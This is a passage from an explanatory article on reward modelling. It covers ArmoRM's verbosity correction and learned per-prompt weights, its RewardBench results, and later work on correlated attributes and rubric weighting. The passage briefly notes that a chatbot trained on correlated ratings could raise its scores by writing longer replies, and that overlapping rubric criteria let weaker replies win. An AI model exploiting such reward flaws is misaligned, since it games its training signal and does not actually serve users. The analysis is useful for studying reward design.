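The right side shows that the penalty for verbosity also depends on the prompt. Wang and colleagues want safety to dominate for prompts that could easily lead to an unsafe reply, and helpfulness to dominate for maths problems. The network learns these weights from pairs of replies in which one is preferred, by increasing the reward of the preferred reply relative to the other, while the rest of the model stays fixed.

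#### What the correction leaves out

After the correction, each rating has zero correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback as a whole, but not necessarily for a particular kind of prompt. The final reward may also be correlated with verbosity, because the weights change from prompt to prompt. For example, suppose the safety rating has $\lambda = 0.5$ and a suicidal user asks for help. A long, careful reply with 0.95 for safety and 0.70 for verbosity gets a corrected safety score of $0.95 - 0.5 \times 0.70 = 0.60$, while a curt reply with 0.80 and 0.30 gets 0.65. If safety has nearly all the weight, the curt reply gets the higher reward.

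The correction also removes correlation with length that isn't bias, since a complete answer is often longer than an incomplete one and deserves a higher helpfulness rating. ArmoRM leaves other correlations in place, such as the one between the two of its 19 ratings that both measure helpfulness. Wang and colleagues kept these two separate because different raters had used different instructions.

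On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two replies, ArmoRM scored 89.0 overall and 92.2 on safety. A reward model of the same size that outputs a single score got 83.6 and 87.8. Wang and colleagues credit the multiple ratings and the learned weights, but they report no version without the verbosity correction or with fixed weights, so the size of each contribution is unknown.

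### Correlated attributes in later reward models

Like ArmoRM, *BiasReducer* (2026) reduces a reward model's dependence on attributes of the reply, but it doesn't aim for a correlation of zero. It finds the direction in the model's internal representation that varies with an attribute and adjusts the reward calculation along it, choosing the adjustment that changes the rewards most while keeping the loss of accuracy on human preferences within a fixed limit. If part of the correlation with length is real, removing that part should make the model worse at predicting preferences, so the limit gives some protection that ArmoRM's rule lacks.

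*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes how a model may treat the type of prompt as a cause of the reward if each objective appears in the training data mainly with one type of prompt. A correction for verbosity can't solve this problem. To prevent it, the paper trains a second network to guess the objective from the model's internal representation, and trains the model to make that guess fail. ArmoRM seems vulnerable to the same problem because its safety ratings come only from BeaverTails and each training example has ratings only from its own dataset, so the safety score for a maths problem is an extrapolation.

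Correlation can also be useful. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) analyses a model that learns an overall preference and several attributes from one shared representation. The theory assumes that the attributes, taken together, rise with overall preference. This is plausible for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but less so for a request for weapon instructions, where the most detailed reply is also the least safe.

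ArmoRM is now used mainly as a research tool. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) takes its 19 ratings without the learned weights, trains chatbots on equal mixtures of two of them, and tests on five, including three not used in training. Because the ratings correlate, a chatbot could improve on those three by writing longer replies. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, studies the internal workings of ArmoRM and a single-score model. It found that how much a component contributes to the reward doesn't predict the effect of intervening on that component. Named ratings may make ArmoRM's reward easier to read, but they don't explain how the model arrives at each rating.

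Rubric rewards have a related problem with double counting. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out that when several criteria overlap, equal weights credit the same property more than once, so the weaker of two replies can win. If three of five equally weighted criteria reward a warm tone, tone makes up 60% of the total, even if the judge makes no mistakes. The paper estimates weights from the prompt and rubric alone and uses them for every reply, much as ArmoRM's weights depend only on the prompt.

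*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria during training, so that a chatbot can't rely on satisfying any one of them. This often fails when criteria overlap. If a rubric states the same requirement three times and training drops each criterion with probability 0.2, the requirement disappears in only 0.8% of cases ($0.2^3$). The paper therefore groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a whole, which raises the figure to 20%. Grouping by wording catches repeated requirements, but it can't detect halo between criteria that look unrelated, such as "takes the person seriously" and "points to a helpline".
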